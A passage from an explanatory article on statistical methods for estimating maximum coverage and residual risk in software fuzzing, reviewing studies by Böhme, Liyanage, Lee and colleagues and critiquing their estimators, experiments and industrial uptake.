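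Adaptive bias can't be the only cause. Liyanage and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they treated the blocks found in a week as the total. They gave each block a fixed probability based on how often inputs had reached it and sampled from those probabilities, so there was no adaptive bias. The estimates still gave almost no information about the total until the simulated campaign had run about a tenth of the inputs needed to find every block. After that, they were within 3 percent of the total.

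If a campaign needed 30 days to find everything, three days might be enough for a good estimate, but the tester doesn't know how long the campaign needs.

Analysing the source code didn't give a reliable total either. The static analysis tool SVF counted 8,850 reachable blocks in ffmpeg, although AFL++ had already covered 22,555. In one of the small programs, SVF counted 228, while AFL++ could reach only 104. Liyanage and colleagues still recommend using both static analysis and statistical estimation, and point out that a statistical estimate at least improves as the campaign continues.

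### Killable mutants

Researchers have also tried species estimators in mutation analysis, a way of judging test suites. A tool makes copies of a program, each with one small change, and checks how many of these "mutants" the tests detect, or "kill". Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Judging a test suite fairly therefore requires knowing how many mutants can be killed. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) described Böhme's approach as a promising way to estimate this number.

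In *Empirical Evaluation of Frequency Based Statistical Models for Estimating Killable Mutants* (2024), Kuznetsov, Gambi and colleagues tested 12 estimators on ten Java projects from the Apache Commons collection. They treated each mutant as a species and each test as a sample that could kill several mutants. To find out how many mutants were killable, they spent six months classifying about 100 surviving mutants from each project by hand. Of these 1,016 mutants, only 42 were unkillable.

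Applying 12 estimators to ten projects could have produced 120 estimates, but only 79 were usable. Only 13 of those had a 95 percent confidence interval that overlapped the interval from the manual classification. Chao's estimator produced eight usable estimates, which were off by 18 percent on average, and only one of their intervals overlapped the manual one.

Kuznetsov and colleagues then changed what counted as one sample. Java developers group test methods into classes, so the same test suite can be treated as many small samples or fewer large ones. The estimated total should be about the same either way. With randomly generated tests, Chao's two estimates could be compared for six projects. They differed by 29 percent on average, and their intervals did not overlap for any project.

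This is strong evidence against using the estimators on ordinary test suites, but weaker evidence about fuzzing. Developers choose their tests deliberately and have little reason to write one that repeats another, so the number of singletons partly reflects their habits. The automatically generated suites weren't purely random samples either, because the generator had removed redundant tests. Kuznetsov and colleagues offer a practical alternative for mutants, calculating that classifying 100 of them by hand gives an estimate within 2 percent of the true value.

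### Programs built with a known total

Maximum coverage is known only for small programs, which may not represent large ones. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose generating large programs whose maximum coverage is known in advance. They start from a randomly generated grammar, a set of rules that defines which inputs are valid. A tool then builds a parser for that grammar by turning each rule into a procedure and each choice within a rule into a branch. They also add some code that no input can reach, so that an estimator that always returns 100 percent would be wrong.

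The plan is to generate 100 parsers averaging 100,000 lines and run AFL++ on each 100 times for at least 24 hours. The proposal contains no results yet. An estimator would count as accurate if its 90 percent confidence intervals consistently contained the true total.

A second experiment would repeat the check on sample size with 32 real programs. Fuzzing researchers often save effort by recording which code the fuzzer covered in each 15-minute interval, rather than for each input. Changing the interval to 5 or 60 minutes shouldn't change the estimated total much, but it might in greybox fuzzing, because AFL++ works on one saved file for a while and can hit the same rare branch many times in a burst. If the whole burst falls within one interval, the branch counts as a singleton.

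Completeness may be easier to estimate for generated parsers than for real software. The parsers reproduce the branching of a large program but not the way its data restricts which branches an input can take. A parser without a check like the one for the four-byte identifier wouldn't reproduce the false asymptotes that such checks cause, although the researchers say they could add such constraints.

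### Waiting until singletons equal doubletons

Early inaccuracy would matter less if testers could tell when an estimate had become trustworthy. One proposed signal is that the number of singletons, f1, has fallen to the number of doubletons, f2. It comes from Liyanage's PhD thesis, *Quantitative Decision-Making for Automated Software Testing* (2023), which Böhme co-supervised.

The reasoning is simplest when all species are equally likely and the campaign is expected to produce each one λ times. The approximations behind the Chao1 formula then make f1 about λ × f0 and f2 about λ/2 × f1, so f1 and f2 are equal when λ is 2. By then the fuzzer has found about 86 percent of the species, and there are twice as many singletons as undiscovered species. From that point on, f1 stays above f0, so the number of species found plus f1 is an upper limit on the total. In the libjpeg-turbo example, there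 were still 95 singletons and 42 doubletons after 24 hours. Applying the rule then would have meant continuing, and the fuzzer did find about 300 more paths.

The proof covers only equally likely species. Suppose a program has 100 species that each appear once per thousand inputs, and another 10,000 that each appear once per trillion. After 2,000 inputs there will be about 27 singletons and 27 doubletons, but more than 10,000 species will still be undiscovered. Supporters of the criterion accept that such cases are possible but assume they are rare in practice.

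The figures in *Reachable Coverage* give some reason to doubt this. Reversing the jackknife formulas recovers the average counts from the published estimates. For readelf after three hours, they are about 61 singletons and 89 doubletons, so on average the campaigns had already passed the point where the two are equal. Fewer than 61 blocks should then have remained undiscovered, but AFL++ found another 625 by the end of the week. After a day, singletons outnumbered doubletons again, by about 155 to 63. These are averages over 30 campaigns, and individual campaigns may have differed, but they suggest that a campaign can meet the criterion too early and then stop meeting it.

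In February 2026, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues proposed a direct test in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*. The paper is a registered report, which describes an experiment before researchers carry it out, so it contains no results.

Attanayake and colleagues plan to run AFL++ on real programs both normally and as a blackbox fuzzer, with coverage feedback switched off. Both versions will start from the same seeds, and the researchers assume that both could eventually reach the same code. The blackbox version has no adaptive bias, so if that bias has become negligible in the normal version when f1 equals f2, the two estimates of the total should agree. The researchers will also compare 12 estimators with the known totals of ten generated parsers. They plan 30 runs per program, each lasting seven days, or up to 14 if f1 hasn't fallen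 to f2 by then.

If the estimates match the known totals and the two fuzzers agree, the criterion will have strong support. If the estimates are accurate but the fuzzers disagree, that would suggest something other than adaptive bias is affecting the results. Disagreement on the real programs alone would be harder to interpret. A blackbox fuzzer finds new code much more slowly, and the estimators provide little information about species far rarer than those already seen. Its estimate could be lower simply because it had explored less of the program.

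## Correcting the residual-risk estimate, and where the idea is used

The discovery probability is an upper bound on residual risk, so a tester who only wants to bound the chance of hitting a bug doesn't need to know the total number of species. But its Good-Turing estimate, f1 / n, can be too low or too high. A greybox fuzzer gets better at reaching new code as it learns, so an estimate based on its whole history can be too low. One input can also cover hundreds of new blocks at once, so counting every block as a separate discovery makes the estimate too high.

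### How learning raises the risk

Suppose a bug appears only when a file meets two conditions, and random changes to the original seed produce each one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The chance of producing both at once is 1 in 100 million. When the fuzzer finds a file that meets one condition, it saves the file as a new seed. If it then picks that seed one time in ten, the chance that the next input triggers the bug rises to about 1 in 100,000. The residual risk is now a thousand times higher, even though the campaign still hasn't found a bug.

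In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz published the first probabilistic analysis of this effect. They found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when such an estimate falls to the permitted maximum might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the actual risk down to that level.

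In a thesis plan from the same year, Liyanage describes experiments that use a modified libFuzzer, a greybox fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, to measure the actual discovery probability. The plan also outlines a proof that adaptive bias shrinks as the campaign generates more inputs, as Böhme argued in 2018.

Adaptive bias can also push the estimate up, as it did for libjpeg-turbo at 12 hours.

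### Two estimators for a fuzzer that changes

The sampling probabilities change only when the fuzzer adds a seed. Böhme and colleagues therefore treat a greybox campaign as a series of blackbox campaigns, each lasting from one new seed to the next.

The Reset estimator starts counting singletons from when the fuzzer added a recent seed, and the tester chooses how many seeds to go back. A short window reflects the fuzzer's current behaviour but contains little data.

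Their Mean Local estimator keeps separate counts for each seed. It estimates the discovery probability for inputs derived from that seed, then weights the result by q, the probability that the fuzzer picks the seed next:

U = sum over all seeds of q × (f1 / n)

Here f1 and n are the seed's own counts. A seed with no singletons gets 1 / (n + 2) instead, and a seed that the fuzzer hasn't used yet gets 1.

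Suppose a fuzzer has three seeds:

| Seed | Chance of being picked | Inputs derived from it | Singletons | Contribution to U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.000012 |
| B | 39% | 10,000 | 30 | 0.00117 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Mean Local estimate is about 0.011. Pooling all the inputs would give 50 / 1,010,000, or about 0.00005, because seed A's long history far outweighs that of the newer seeds. But nearly 90 percent of the Mean Local estimate comes from seed C, which the tester knows nothing about. A fuzzer that keeps adding seeds will keep the estimate high for this reason alone.

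### Forecasting the decline

Liyanage also found that the discovery probability falls roughly along a straight line when plotted against the number of inputs, with both axes logarithmic. Liyanage fitted lines to only 10,000 inputs from campaigns of a billion, and for most programs they explained more than 97 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the actual values. If the discovery probability falls steadily over five orders of magnitude, however, the unexplained 3 percent still allows a typical error of nearly a factor of two.

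In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage and colleagues used the same regularity to forecast the coverage rate, measured here as new blocks per 15-minute interval. The method has four steps:

1. Take a stretch of the campaign and list which blocks the fuzzer covered in each interval.
2. Shuffle the intervals. Each block keeps its count, but the order in which the fuzzer learned disappears, so the stretch resembles a blackbox campaign.
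3. Estimate the coverage rate from the singletons and doubletons in the shuffled data.
4. Repeat this for many overlapping stretches, fit a straight line to the estimates on logarithmic axes, and extend it.

Liyanage and colleagues compared this method with a standard formula from ecology, using 30 week-long AFL++ campaigns on each of five programs. The ecological formula usually predicted too steep a fall in the rate, and its error grew with the length of the forecast. This is expected because the formula treats all undiscovered blocks as equally likely, which makes the predicted rate fall exponentially. The new method was more accurate on four of the five programs, including for forecasts up to three times the length of the campaign so far.

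They also used each method to predict when the coverage rate would fall to a chosen target. For the font library FreeType2, the actual rate around the time predicted by the new method missed the target by a median of 72 percent, compared with 149 percent for the ecological formula. For the file-inspection tool readelf, the new method missed by 143 percent and the ecological formula by 97 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Forecasts this inaccurate can help set a rough budget, but not a precise stopping time.

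Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* gives a reason to distrust long forecasts from any method. Some discoveries may be so rare that they don't visibly affect the curve until much later, so a campaign's data can't rule them out, however long it has run. A forecast also applies only to the fuzzer that produced the data. The article points out that someone may write a new fuzzer in five lines of Python and find many good bugs in a product that a sophisticated fuzzer seemed to have exhausted.

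### One input, hundreds of new blocks

When each input belongs to one species, the coverage rate and the discovery probability are the same. When one input can cover many blocks, they separate:

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

Suppose one input in 100 enters an unexplored part of a program, each of those inputs covers 500 new blocks, and one in 50 of those inputs triggers a bug. The residual risk is 0.02 percent and the discovery probability is 1 percent, but the coverage rate is five new blocks per input on average.

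Lee and Böhme use an imaginary program to show what happens when a tester uses f1 / n, an estimate of the coverage rate, to estimate the discovery probability. An input covers 20 to 30 blocks in the program's frequently visited part and about 1,000 in its rarely visited part.

| Inputs run | Singleton blocks | Inputs containing a singleton | f1 / n | Lee and Böhme's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
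| 1 | 23 | 1 | 23.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 4 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1,021 | 3 | 10.21 | 0.03 |
| 190 | 1,533 | 3 | 8.07 | 0.02 |

The 100th input is the first to enter the rarely visited part. It raises f1 / n from 0.04 to 10.21, which is possible for an expected number of new blocks but not for a probability. The estimate then stays high for a long time because few later inputs return to that part and turn its singletons into doubletons.

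Böhme's 2018 formula divides by the total number of block occurrences. If each of the first 99 inputs covered about 25 blocks, the formula would give roughly 0.002 before the 100th input and 0.29 after it. The result stays below one, but a single input still raises it more than a hundredfold.

To correct the estimate, Lee and Böhme count the inputs that contain at least one singleton and divide by n. The reasoning is the same as for the original Good-Turing estimator, except that each such input counts as one discovery whether it covered one new block or a thousand. Ma and Anne Chao had developed this estimator in 1993 for Chinese poems, in which certain characters tend to appear together.

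Counting the inputs that contain a singleton directly would require a record of which blocks each input covered. For the network library Libpcap, a day of fuzzing would produce a table with more than six trillion cells. Lee and Böhme avoid this by keeping only groups of singletons that appeared in the same input, which they call singleton clusters. When a later input covers one of those blocks, the algorithm removes the block from its group and stops counting the group once it is empty. The number of remaining groups equals the number of inputs that contain a singleton.

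They also stop monitoring blocks that add no information. If an "if" statement always leads to one of two branches, the branches already show which inputs reached the statement. This excluded 43 percent of blocks from monitoring on average without changing the estimate, and the fuzzer ran 1.8 times as fast.

### How much the correction helps

Lee and Böhme tested the estimator on eight programs from FuzzBench, running 20 campaigns on each. They used AFL++ with its coverage feedback turned off, so there was no adaptive bias. To measure the actual discovery probability after n inputs, they ran another n inputs and counted how many covered a block that the first n had missed. The table gives averages over 24 hours, in discoveries per million inputs.

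| Program | Actual discovery probability | Error of f1 / n | Error of new estimator | New error as share of old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 101 | 1,020 | 16.9 | 2% |
| Freetype2 | 53.8 | 145 | 9.4 | 7% |
| Libxml2 | 295 | 413 | 31.1 | 8% |
| Libjpeg | 2.29 | 5.56 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Zlib | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 25% |
| Libpcap | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.033 | 35% |
| Jsoncpp | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 71% |
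| Libpng | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 95% |

The corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The four largest programs, each with more than 36,000 blocks, had the largest gains. After 24 hours, one Freetype2 campaign had 425 singletons, but they formed only 59 clusters. Of the next n inputs, 58 covered something new, so the cluster count was an almost exact prediction, while the singleton count was about seven times too high.

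The new estimator hardly helped on Libpng, where few singletons appeared together. After six hours, one campaign had nine singletons in nine clusters, so the two estimates were identical. With counts this small, chance matters more than the choice of estimator, and both estimates were nine times too high because only one of the next n inputs made a discovery.

Lee and Böhme then simulated a tester who stops when the estimate falls below a threshold. Leaving out Libpcap, the stopping time was typically off by 127 percent with f1 / n and 17 percent with the new estimator. For Sqlite3 and a threshold of one in 1,000, the tester should have stopped after 6.4 minutes. The new estimator fell below the threshold after 7.2 minutes, and f1 / n did so after almost six hours.

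The Libpcap measurement, which made both estimators seem hours late, is doubtful. The actual discovery probability supposedly fell below the threshold of one in 100 million after 1.6 minutes, but by then AFL++ had run only about half a million inputs, too few to measure such a small probability. When none of the next n inputs made a discovery, Lee and Böhme substituted the lowest non-zero value from the whole campaign, which probably explains the early time.

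The new estimate is more accurate than f1 / n but less conservative. Because f1 / n was usually too high, it gave testers a safety margin. The new estimate is close to the actual value but can fall above or below it. For Libxml2 and a threshold of one in 1,000, relying on it would have ended the campaign about two minutes early on average. A tester who wants an upper limit therefore needs to add a margin of error.

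### Tests on real bugs

To compare the estimates with the actual residual risk, Lee and Böhme ran five campaigns on each of four programs in which blackbox fuzzing finds crashes within a day. They could calculate how much risk had remained at earlier points because they knew which bugs each campaign eventually found.

| Program | Average number of different crashes found | Error of f1 / n, as a multiple of the actual risk | Error of new estimator, as a multiple of the actual risk |
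|---|---|---|---|
| Assimp | 5.6 | 1,091 | 53 |
| File | 4.4 | 124 | 39 |
| Harfbuzz | 4.2 | 3,557 | 348 |
| Libxml2 | 6.0 | 1,190 | 108 |

Lee and Böhme describe the improvement as one to two orders of magnitude, but the table shows a factor of 20 for Assimp, about ten for Harfbuzz and Libxml2, and only three for File. The remaining error is large because most new code doesn't contain a bug, and no method of counting coverage can correct for that. The estimate is useful as an upper bound, but a client shouldn't read it as the likely rate of failures. The calculation also leaves out any bug that none of the campaigns found.

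### Combining the two corrections

For greybox fuzzing, Lee and Böhme replaced singletons with singleton clusters in the Mean Local formula. They compared the resulting estimator with the two from 2021 on the same eight programs, this time with coverage feedback turned on.

| Estimator | Average error across the eight programs |
|---|---|
| Reset | about 2,600 times too low |
| Mean Local | about 70 times too high |
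| Mean Local with clusters | about 33 times too high |

These are averages on a logarithmic scale, which treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally wrong. By absolute error instead, Reset was the best of the three on all eight programs. This was only because an estimate that is too low can't be off by more than the actual value, so an estimator that always returned zero would have scored almost as well.

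Clusters reduced the average error on Sqlite3 from about 28 times too high to 2.3 times too high. On Zlib they made almost no difference, and the estimates with and without them were both about 600 times too high. Lee and Böhme attribute the poor results on some programs to newly added seeds that the fuzzer hasn't yet used, the problem that seed C illustrates above.

Part of Reset's error may come from its formula. Lee and Böhme describe Reset as using data only from a recent window, but their printed formula divides the singletons in that window by all the inputs in the campaign. If the last seed arrived a million inputs ago in a campaign of 100 million, the estimate is 100 times lower than it would be if the formula divided by only the window's inputs.

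The measure of the actual value is also less suitable for greybox fuzzing. When a greybox fuzzer covers a new block, it saves that input and alters it, so many of the following inputs cover the same block. If Lee and Böhme counted discoveries as they did for blackbox fuzzing, as their description suggests, each of those inputs counts as another discovery. The result is an average over the next n inputs, during which the fuzzer keeps adapting, and it can be much higher than the chance that the next input makes a discovery. For Sqlite3, the measured value averaged 9.6 percent, compared with 0.01 percent without feedback.

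No estimator for greybox campaigns is yet reliable to within a factor of ten. A tester who needs a defensible estimate could then run a separate blackbox campaign from the seeds the greybox fuzzer has collected. The blackbox campaign's sampling probabilities would be fixed, so the cluster estimate would apply, but only to inputs generated that way.

### Use in research and tools

The most widely deployed tool derived from STADS is Entropic, a scheduler that Böhme, Valentin Manès and Sang Kil Cha published in 2020. It chooses which seed a fuzzer should alter next, rather than when the fuzzer should stop. Entropic treats program behaviours as species and favours seeds whose altered copies reveal the most information about those behaviours, measured by Shannon entropy. It is now part of libFuzzer and is on by default.

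Hoang Lam Nguyen and Lars Grunske published BeDivFuzz in 2022. It uses diversity measures from ecology to assess how evenly a fuzzer exercises a program's behaviours. BeDivFuzz comes from outside Böhme's group, but it also aims to generate better inputs rather than measure risk.

The Fuzzing Book, which Böhme co-wrote, teaches the stopping problem in a chapter where readers can run the Good-Turing estimator and compare its estimate with what the fuzzer finds next.

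Böhme also co-wrote the 2021 paper on greybox risk, the coverage-rate paper and the paper on singleton clusters, so most of the evidence that the corrected estimators work comes from the group that designed them.

### Use in industry

Ramon Barakat of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS presented *Towards the Absence of Bugs* (2022) at a testing conference organised by the standards body ETSI. His approach combines Good-Turing with static analysis, which examines code without running it and produces many false alarms. For each warning, a tool looks for inputs that could trigger the suspected fault. The warning is false if no such input can exist, and real if a test triggers the fault. The tool estimates the residual risk of the undecided warnings and sorts them into classes such as low and medium.

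Barakat's slides recommend a calibration period, followed by monitoring the trend in the Good-Turing values and stopping when they no longer change significantly, rather than stopping at a fixed probability. This avoids choosing a threshold, but it gives up the numerical limit on risk that made the estimate attractive. A flat trend can also mean that the fuzzer is stuck at a check it hasn't passed.

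The security practitioner bshastry was more doubtful, writing in 2018 that testers could not "mechanically" rely on Good-Turing to decide when to stop fuzzing. Besides the concerns about noise and thresholds, bshastry noted that libFuzzer, unlike AFL, did not then calculate an identifier for each input's path, so counting path singletons in libFuzzer would have required extra code.

Neither Barakat nor bshastry reports stopping real campaigns at a fixed discovery probability, and none of the research papers names a company that does, though some companies may do so without publishing it. A supplier who claims to have used this rule should therefore be able to show which estimator it used, what it counted as a species and why it chose its threshold. The literature gives little guidance on choosing a threshold. Böhme's 2018 article uses one in 100 million as an example and Lee and Böhme's conference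 slides use one in a million, but neither figure comes from an analysis of how much risk is acceptable.
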